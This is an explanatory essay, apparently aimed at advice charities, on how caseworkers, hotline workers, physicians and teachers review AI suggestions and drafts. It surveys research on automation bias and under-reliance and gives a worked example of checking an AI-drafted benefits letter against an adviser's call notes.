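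The 81% figure is fragile because it rests on four questions that the researchers labelled easy based on the control group's high scores. Some labels relied on as few as eight people, so a question could have counted as easy partly because those eight were lucky. That would inflate the unaided score and therefore the break-even point. Three questions that all 125 caseworkers answered avoid this problem, since the researchers chose them in advance. Accuracy on these was 58% unaided, 82% after a correct suggestion and 25% after a wrong one, which gives a break-even point of 59%.

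The formula also ignores severity, so a charity should demand higher accuracy than it gives if the chatbot's mistakes are mostly wrong refusals.

### Correct suggestions that went unused

Once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, caseworkers' scores no longer rose as fast as its accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Someone who followed every suggestion from the best group of chatbots would have scored about 98%, but caseworkers who used them averaged 76%. On hard questions, they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was correct.

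Scores may not have levelled off as clearly as the name implies. Between the least accurate group of chatbots and the middle group, average chatbot accuracy rose by 24 points and caseworkers' scores by 16. Between the middle group and the best, chatbot accuracy rose by another 11 points and scores by only three. But the middle group had just 17 caseworkers, so some of this flattening could be chance. The gap of more than 20 points for the best group is too large to be explained by chance.

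Gosciak and colleagues think the gap comes from a lack of trust, but their results suggest that more trust would solve only part of the problem. A caseworker who cannot tell good suggestions from bad will accept some and reject others more or less regardless of quality. Many of the accepted suggestions will be wrong if the chatbot is poor, and nearly all the rejected ones will be right if it is excellent. Over-reliance and under-reliance thus have the same cause, and persuading caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

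Whether unused correct suggestions or wrong suggestions are the larger problem depends partly on how accurate the chatbot is. On the 35 questions, caseworkers answered wrongly 27% of the time after a correct suggestion and about 82% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, once a chatbot is right more than three-quarters of the time, caseworkers make more mistakes after correct suggestions than after wrong ones. This supports Gosciak and colleagues' view that unused correct suggestions will be the larger problem as chatbots improve.

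An adviser who ignores a correct suggestion usually leaves the client no worse off than if the charity had no chatbot. But replacing a correct answer with the chatbot's wrong one does leave the client worse off, so a charity deciding whether to introduce a tool has good reason to give this kind of mistake more weight.

### From the test to real work

The experiment may exaggerate over-reliance because participants could not look anything up. In a real case they could have opened the official guidance, and more than 60% said they use Google at least once a day at work. The researchers also picked the most plausible wrong suggestion available for each question, so the errors were harder to spot than typical ones. On average, participants said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

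Other features made the test easier than real work. The suggestions appeared automatically, so participants didn't have to phrase a good question. The correct suggestions were the most helpful the researchers could find, and no client was waiting. Even so, 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check halfway through, but their scores were not significantly lower than everyone else's.

Nava also tried its chatbot in real casework. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time, and was higher at sites where staff handled quick enquiries than at sites where they worked with clients over a long period. Some results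 suggested that the tool made the work less of a strain, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The pilot did not show whether caseworkers gave clients better answers. The evaluation's headline result, a 40% average improvement in accuracy, comes from the experiment alone, although summaries such as Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attribute it to both the experiment and the pilot.

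The pilot does give some idea of when caseworkers choose to ask the chatbot. Caseworkers told Nava PBC that they used it to fill gaps in their knowledge and to double-check steps and documents before advising a client (*Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot*, 2025). Some did not open it when they felt they already knew the answer. If that is common, real caseworkers avoid many of the situations in which wrong advice did most harm in the experiment, where a suggestion appeared beside every question. A charity could lose this protection by buying software that automatically displays an AI answer in every case.

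The real chatbot also quoted its sources directly, unlike the experimental suggestions, so caseworkers could check its answers. It is unclear how often they did. One caseworker quoted in Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* praised the tool because they didn't have to search for answers elsewhere. Skipping that search saves time while a client is on the phone, but the search might have exposed a mistake.

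### Editing AI-drafted questions in Colorado

In a Colorado trial, caseworkers edited AI drafts, which is a different task from picking an answer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied eight state adjudicators, who decide claims for unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer give conflicting accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator writes to them with further questions. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted these questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

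The adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 sets of questions. Members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior managers then compared sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. They found the AI-assisted sets no better than the unaided ones. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that was not statistically significant. On complex claims, editing the draft took as much time as the tool saved in writing it.

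Yet all eight adjudicators rated the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they were poor judges of how much it helped them, so a favorable staff survey is a weak reason to keep a tool or to trust the review of its drafts.

The average may hide a benefit for some adjudicators. Two said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the sets they wrote with it. Their work was worse than their colleagues' without the tool but just as good with it. This resembles the large gain on hard questions in Los Angeles, although a result from two people could easily fail to replicate. The trial used a small open-weight model that could run on the state's own secure computers, and it did not count how many of the model's errors the adjudicators caught.

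### Hotline workers who overrode faulty scores

Older research on child protection found that people were much better at resisting a computer's mistakes. It covers predictive risk scores, not generated text, and its data are about a decade old. It is still useful because few studies have observed experienced staff making real decisions with a malfunctioning tool.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child welfare hotline a tool that estimated how likely a child was to have further contact with the system or to be removed from home. The tool turned hundreds of items in official records into a score from 1 to 20. Hotline workers used the score, along with what the caller had told them, to decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

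The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown workers incorrect scores. Most were slightly off, but some were far too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using decisions up to December 2017.

Workers relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which cases to send for investigation. If they had followed it alone, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct. Instead, among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose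 scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had identified families who needed help, and had not just agreed with the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

The hotline workers were better at finding danger the tool had missed than at sparing families an unnecessary investigation when its score was too high. They treated most cases with scores that were too high much like correctly scored ones. The exception was the highest band, which the tool marked for near-automatic investigation. Workers sent 66% of all cases in that band for investigation, and still sent 57% of those the tool had put there by mistake.

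De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations, although a study of past records cannot test them. The workers had heard the call. They also had access to the original records, which were often correct even where the tool's inputs were wrong, and time to read them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county let them disagree with the score, and they did so even when it meant asking a supervisor.

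Nothing in the study suggests that the workers knew the tool was faulty. They seem to have corrected its errors without detecting them, because they formed a view of the family from other information and gave the score only some weight. That is very different from reading an AI draft to look for mistakes, and probably more reliable.

The tool also showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded workers and discouraged them from reading the records. Generated text nearly always includes reasons, as the Los Angeles suggestions did. This is one of several reasons not to assume that someone reviewing a fluent letter will do as well as the hotline workers did.

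### The dispute about racial disparities

A stronger claim about the same tool was that human review had made its results fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the hotline workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. The county then supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

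On the corrected data, the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Under the workers' decisions, the figures were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. An article by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives an example of how workers could have narrowed the gap. One worker disregarded an old prison sentence because someone who was in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." Such records could count against a family in the score whether or not they were relevant to the call.

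The workers narrowed the gap only compared with a fully automated system that the county never used. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so it barely changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. This suggests that the workers kept the tool from making the existing gap much wider.

The correction also reversed another result. The tool alone had been 4.5 points more accurate than the workers using it in the first analysis, but it was two points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was better. Correcting an error in identifying children and excluding cases differently had been enough to change the result, which is a reason for caution when a single study of case records favors people or algorithms.

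Later research is more favorable to the algorithm. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This may be because a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Later evidence suggests that disparities also fell once workers could see the Allegheny tool's scores.

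Both findings can be true, because a score may correct a worker's bias in one group of cases while the worker corrects the score's bias in another. But the Allegheny research does not prove that a human reviewer removes an algorithm's bias. The evidence that workers compensated for miscalculated scores is firmer, because researchers could study a known error.

### Social workers correcting an AI scribe

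In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, a South Korean study, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers an AI scribe called Care Fish for two weeks while they worked with older people at home. The social workers said it made documentation more efficient and brought up information they had missed in the conversation. They also found and corrected its errors when they re-entered the notes into their existing record systems.

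That extra step was tedious but may have been useful, because a social worker who transfers a note into another system handles its contents again soon after taking part in the conversation. Some of the British social workers in the Ada Lovelace research skimmed the draft and pasted it in, so they would lose most of that benefit. However, the study's abstract does not give the number of errors the four people missed, so we cannot calculate a detection rate from it.

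Joung and colleagues also observed a less welcome change. Workers began to compare their own observations with the recording and the AI's citations, and to treat these as a kind of authority. Suppose a client says on the recording that she is eating well, but the social worker sees an empty fridge. The AI scribe can cite her words but not the fridge. A worker who treats the recording as the standard of truth may leave out the fridge, even though it is the more important fact, and checking the note against the recording won't reveal the omission. Both clients and workers also spoke differently when they expected to be recorded, which changed the source itself.

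### Why some reviewers succeeded

The hotline workers had information from outside the tool, knowledge of the work, time to use both, and authority to disagree. None of these studies varied those conditions one at a time, so ranking them involves some guesswork, but independent information looks the most important. The hotline workers had the call and the original records, and the South Korean social workers had been present for the conversation. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question, their memory of the rules, and the chatbot's suggestion.

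Knowledge alone gave surprisingly little protection against AI mistakes, as the easy questions in Los Angeles showed. An adviser who half-remembers a rule and reads a confident statement of the opposite cannot tell which is right without looking it up. Access to information is not sufficient either, since comparing Ms Keogh's letter with the notes would not have exposed the mistake about rent.

There is less evidence on whether more time helps reviewers. In Colorado, reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. This may be partly because the trial adjudicators had no backlog to clear, but they may also have been more skilled than average or taken more care because researchers were watching. Extra time probably helps little when a reviewer has nothing to check. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no time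 limit on each question and usually moved on in under 40 seconds.

They were also free to reject any suggestion, but that authority did not stop them from adopting the AI's mistakes. Authority to override matters once a reviewer has grounds to disagree. In Allegheny County, workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases marked for near-automatic investigation, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Without that option, their knowledge of the families could not have changed the outcome.

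A supervisor who receives only an adviser's letter has the authority to correct it but no independent information to check it against. Giving supervisors the notes would probably help more than telling them to read more carefully.

Future caseworkers may have less experience of working without AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether hotline workers who started after the tool was introduced would be as good at overriding it as those who had learned the job without it, but their data could not answer the question. The same question now applies to every charity whose new advisers have had a chatbot since their first day.

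## Automation bias and lapses of attention

Many caseworkers in Los Angeles chose a wrong answer after seeing the chatbot's, although they would probably have answered correctly alone. Psychologists call this automation bias. People show it when they follow an automated output, or take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat that contrary evidence as part of the definition, so following a wrong output is a mistake but not automation bias if the person had no evidence against it.

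On their account, evidence is within reach if a person with the right training could, with effort, recognise it as contrary. This includes official guidance that an adviser can open in a minute, but not a file that nobody could read in the time their employer allows, in which case the workload is at fault. By this standard, only some of the errors in Los Angeles were automation bias, because the caseworkers had only their own knowledge to check the chatbot against. Many must have known the answers to the easy questions, but most did not know the answers to the hard ones.

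The resulting errors can be of commission or omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue, as when Ms Keogh's adviser leaves the invented £60 a month in her letter. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the adviser forgets the payslips because the draft does not mention them.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a flight simulator an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In 1998, Mosier's group described automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, ran further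 experiments for NASA using simulated flying and written scenarios about aircraft, cars and a nuclear power plant. She describes five of these studies in *Automation*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) then brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, which had mostly developed separately.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

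Complacency concerns where people direct their attention. People who supervise an automated system notice fewer of its faults than people who do the same work by hand, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. An adviser who approves drafts while on hold to the council is complacent even if every draft is correct. Automation bias shows only when the output is wrong, and it can also affect people who are not busy. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart trace.

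Anchoring is the pull that a first piece of information has on a later judgement, whoever supplied it. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is their initial estimate, A is the advice and F is their final estimate. If an adviser thinks a client can afford £40 a month, a tool suggests £80, and the adviser settles on £60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk estimates moved 54% of the way. Moving towards advice is often sensible, since two independent estimates are usually better than one. It does harm when the advice is wrong and the person had better grounds for their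 own figure.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring and automation bias in the same 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. They anchored on the AI's estimates, which influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. The researchers counted automation bias as a correct estimate replaced with a wrong one on the AI's advice, which happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or 7%. In another 29 cases the AI's advice led an expert to correct a wrong estimate, and average performance improved. The 7% understates how readily the experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct estimates more often, but their answers ended up further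 from the truth.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Anyone who reviews an AI-drafted letter sees the AI's answer first by default.

Trust in a system is reasonable when it matches what the system can do in the case at hand. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may be right to defer to a system that clearly outperforms them on something they have no practical way to check. They contrast this with a loan officer who tentatively judges a small-business applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, then sees an AI tool rate the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's data include too few people with irregular earnings, but follows it anyway because it has usually been right. That record is little evidence of how accurate the tool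 is for applicants like this one.

People also follow systems they do not trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk scores predicted behaviour well but preferred to use them because a score made decisions less risky for themselves. A caseworker may similarly leave a doubtful sentence in a draft because the manager questions every change. A course on automation bias won't fix this, because the problem is how the organisation treats disagreement.

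### Not looking, and looking without acting

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the system anyway. Ms Keogh's adviser would show weak automation bias by having the call notes open in another window but reading only the draft, then sending it with the invented £60 still there. A colleague would show strong automation bias by reading the notes, finding no £60 and not remembering anyone mentioning it, but leaving it in on the assumption that it came from somewhere in the full transcript the tool had.

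The letter is equally wrong in both cases, but a rule that advisers must open the notes would have helped only the adviser who had not looked at them. The other adviser saw the notes but trusted the tool instead, and needed a reason to believe the notes.

Weak automation bias is plausible, though Jovchevski and colleagues concede that it overlaps with complacency. There is less evidence for strong automation bias. They count the pathology experts as an example because the experts had already reached correct answers on their own. But the experts had given those answers two weeks earlier. The pathology researchers included the gap to keep the first round from influencing the second, so many of the experts may not have known that they were reversing their own answers.

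The same article describes a better example, a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players saw a stranger's record and judged whether the stranger would cooperate. Of those who thought it very unlikely, only 6% cooperated themselves, but 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was presented as coming from an AI. Advice presented as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had drawn the right conclusion from the evidence, but many set that conclusion aside after receiving the AI advice.

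### How a reviewer's attention slips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Several causes add up when, for example, an adviser reviews 40 drafts in an afternoon.

Like most people, the adviser starts by looking for a way to save effort. Checking a letter properly means finding the line in the notes that supports each sentence, then looking for anything in the notes that the letter leaves out. Reading the letter and judging that it sounds right takes a fraction of the time and nearly always leads to the same decision, so every correct draft reinforces the habit of doing the shorter check.

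Relying on an automated system feels safer when people see it as an authority. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human one before they had seen either at work. But people can also follow a system whose accuracy they underestimate. Skitka's participants believed their automated aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, and most still followed its wrong instructions more often than not. An adviser who tells colleagues that the chatbot is unreliable may be no less likely to accept its wrong answers.

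An error can also go unnoticed when each person reasonably assumes that someone else is checking for it. The adviser may assume that the software company tested the tool and that a supervisor will read the letter. The supervisor may assume that the adviser compared the letter with the notes.

A reviewer's attention has probably weakened by the twentieth draft. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Letters are more interesting than a pointer, and an adviser can take breaks, so the decline may be smaller in casework, though no one seems to have measured it.

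The last cause is that errors are rare. When people seldom find what they are looking for, they demand stronger evidence before they report it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

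In the students' data, the miss rate under majority voting rose as the researchers added votes. If each of three people has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With an individual miss rate of 51.1%, a vote of three equally skilled people would miss 51.6%. This does not apply where any one reviewer can hold back a letter. When an adviser and a supervisor disagree about a draft, someone should check the source rather than ask a third colleague to break the tie.

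Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They raised the share of cancerous cells to 50% in the practice images that came with feedback and kept it at 20% in the rest. People then missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the non-practice images. The cells were no easier to recognise, so much of the problem must have been people's expectations. A letter contains many statements and no single yes-or-no answer, so these miss rates do not apply to reviewing letters, but the effect of expectation probably does.

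### Why better tools leave harder errors

As a tool becomes more accurate, reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, because errors are rarer and the remaining ones are harder to spot. New models have largely stopped producing half-finished sentences and contradictory dates, which any reader can spot. The remaining errors are more likely to be plausible figures that are not in the notes, or rules that used to be correct. The invented figures below show how the detection rate can fall even when the reviewer is as careful as before.

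| What the reviewer needs to see the error | Share the reviewer finds | Old tool: errors (missed) | New tool: errors (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft alone | 90% | 60 (6) | 5 (0.5) |
| The source | 50% | 30 (15) | 20 (10) |
| Knowledge of the rules | 20% | 10 (8) | 8 (6.4) |
| Total | 71%, then 49% | 100 (29) | 33 (16.9) |

Clients are better off with the new tool, since fewer errors reach them. But the manager who measured a detection rate of 71% last year can no longer rely on that figure. The reviewer has also lost a useful warning, because a garbled name at the top of a letter is a good reason to read the rest with suspicion.

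An AI's record of correct suggestions may also make reviewers less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much of the drop they caused. The review adds that fluent, assured prose may make automation bias more likely. This is plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

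### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

If automation bias came mainly from ignorance of AI's faults, people who had studied those faults should resist it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

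Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

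| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The trial gave half marks for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, according to its registry record on MedPath, so the second row shows a score, not the percentage of physicians who were right.

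These averages cover all six patients, but only three came with bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model at all, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

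Unlike the caseworkers in Los Angeles, these physicians could look things up, but they still let the errors through. This fits the definition of automation bias well, although the published results do not show whether the physicians failed to look for contrary evidence (the weak form) or found it and discounted it (the strong form).

The training may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The flawed advice was wrong in half of all cases, far more often than an organisation would accept from a tool, although so many errors might have made the physicians more suspicious. For a charity, the useful finding is that physicians did not reliably catch a model's mistakes even after 20 hours of training, far more than most caseworkers will ever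 get.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, so the physicians had evidently not copied its assessments wholesale. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, they also had their own information, because they had examined the patients themselves. But the comparison did not test how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

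### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI

Anyone reviewing finished work may hesitate to change it, whether a person or a machine produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests how an AI label affects this hesitation. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, though it deserved 8 or 2, depending on the version they saw. They randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI system, and asked the teachers to give their own. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

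When a mark that was too harsh appeared under a colleague's name, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one. When the same mark appeared under an AI's name, they were 1.59 points away. Adjusting for the teachers' subject and county gave a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the teachers' marks were about 1.9 points away under a colleague's name and 1.8 under the AI's, and the difference was not significant.

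The AI label mattered only when the mark was too harsh, and even then it accounted for the smaller part of the uncorrected error. Teachers had the correct answers in front of them, yet left nearly half of the three-point error in place when a colleague had made it. Some of that is probably anchoring on the mark of 5, but no group marked the work from scratch, so the teachers' ordinary marking habits may also explain part of it.

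Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". If advisers react the same way, they will let a chatbot's wrong "no" stand more often than its wrong "yes". A wrong "no" is usually the worse mistake for a client who then never claims. The idea needs testing on benefits questions before anyone relies on it.

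The effect is better supported than the study's explanation of it. A statistical analysis attributed about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was and 47% to how responsible they thought it was. These shares overlap, and teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

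The teachers most inclined to leave the AI's harsh marks unchanged were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were too uncertain to justify a charity choosing its reviewers by age. A charity also has no reason to assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

### Is it rational to follow a tool that is usually right?

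If a tool is right 99% of the time and the adviser 90%, following the tool looks like good judgement, and calling it a bias seems unfair. There is also serious evidence that professionals make too little use of AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing on average from seeing them. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

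One of Skitka's experiments partly supports the objection and partly contradicts it. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

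| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The objection is right about average accuracy, since students with the aid got five more events right. They gained about 11 on the routine events and lost about six on the twelve where the aid failed. (The figure of about six comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.) But that calculation counts every event equally. If each event the aid got wrong mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a routine one, the students with the aid did worse overall. In advice work, the ratio could easily be 20, because one missed deadline can lead to someone losing their home, while most sentences do no harm if they are slightly off.

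The students could also have done better than either obeying or ignoring the aid by letting it alert them and then reading the gauge. An adviser can usually make a similar check, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Suppose 1% of the deadlines in a tool's letters are wrong, checking the notes would reveal 60% of those errors, and a missed deadline costs a client £2,000 on average. Checking is then worth 0.01 × 0.6 × £2,000, or £12 a letter, for perhaps a minute of work. Spending that minute on whether the letter should say "discussed" or "talked about" is worth nothing, so it is rational for an adviser to follow the tool on wording but check every deadline.

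A doubt can be worth acting on even when it is probably mistaken. Ms Keogh's adviser does not remember her agreeing to pay £60 a month, but memory is fallible and the tool is usually right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are invented, and that the adviser would doubt eight of those and 5% of the 990 true ones, which is about 50. Only eight of those 58 doubts, or roughly one in seven, would be justified. An adviser who dismissed every doubt would be right about six times out of seven, and could reasonably feel that experience supports the habit. But the adviser should still call the client if sending a false statement would be more than about seven times as bad as making the call.

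Deferring to the tool makes most sense when the reviewer knows little and has nothing to check against. A volunteer facing one of the hard benefits questions from Los Angeles would do better to follow a good tool than to guess. But that makes the volunteer a poor choice of reviewer, because an organisation uses review to catch the tool's errors, and someone who always follows the tool will catch none of them. The harm grows with scale, because a hundred advisers working from memory will misremember a rule in different ways, while a tool can repeat the same mistake in every letter where the rule comes up.

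## Checking drafted letters and case records

Each caseworker in the Los Angeles experiment had one question to answer and one suggestion to weigh. Reviewing a letter is less well defined, because nobody has singled out the statements that might be wrong, and the subjects and the space given to each are already set in the draft. Reviewers tend to improve that draft without asking what a different letter would have contained, so anchoring affects the choice of content as well as the figures.

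Polished writing adds to the problem because readers have long taken it as a sign of care. When a tired colleague leaves a deadline out of a letter, the rest of the letter often looks rushed too, and the reviewer slows down. A letter drafted by a language model reads just as smoothly when the deadline is missing, so the reviewer doesn't get that warning.

### Two ways to check one letter

Suppose an adviser at a disability charity types these notes after speaking to a client, Martin Doyle: "Call 20 October. PIP refused, decision letter dated 2 October. Wants to challenge. Explained mandatory reconsideration, must ask DWP within one month. Physio letter would help but don't wait for it. Two falls in shower since August, lives alone, I'll send contact for council occupational therapy. Needs large print."

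PIP is Personal Independence Payment, a British benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it, and a mandatory reconsideration is the internal review that a claimant normally has to request before appealing to a tribunal. The AI tool drafts this:

> Dear Mr Doyle,
>
> Thank you for calling on 20 October. I am sorry that the DWP has refused your claim for Personal Independence Payment. I understand how worrying this must be, especially as you live alone.
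>
> You can ask the DWP to look at its decision again. This is called a mandatory reconsideration. A letter from your physiotherapist about how your condition affects you would strengthen your case. Once you have it, please contact the DWP and explain why you disagree.
>
> Please get in touch if you have any questions.

An adviser who reads the draft before the notes will ask whether each sentence is right. The call was on 20 October, the DWP did refuse the claim, and a physiotherapist's letter would help. Only "once you have it" conflicts with the notes, but it sounds like a sensible order of steps, so the adviser might tone down the sympathy in the first paragraph and approve the letter without correcting that phrase.

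Another adviser leaves the draft closed, reads the notes, and writes down what the letter has to do:

- tell Mr Doyle to ask for the reconsideration by 2 November
- tell him not to wait for the physiotherapist
- give him the occupational therapy contact, because of the falls
- go out in large print

This adviser then opens the draft, looks for each item and finds none of them. She or he now notices "Once you have it", because it contradicts the second item. A physiotherapist's letter can take weeks, so if Mr Doyle followed the draft he could easily miss the deadline. The DWP can accept a late request if there is a good reason, but it can also refuse.

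The list works because anything missing from the letter shows up as an unticked line. It also makes the adviser form a view before reading the AI's draft, which should reduce the draft's influence on them.

A list would omit the man's falls in the shower if the adviser had forgotten them and had not typed anything about them. It also won't help the adviser spot an invented sentence, so the adviser has to trace each statement in the draft back to the notes as well. A standard printed checklist for refused claims would be quicker and would include the deadline, but it would not include the falls.

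### Physicians who edited drafts and left the errors in

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check drafted replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians worked through 18 messages like those patients send through a portal, a secure website for contacting a clinic. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

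On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, as epocrates also reports.

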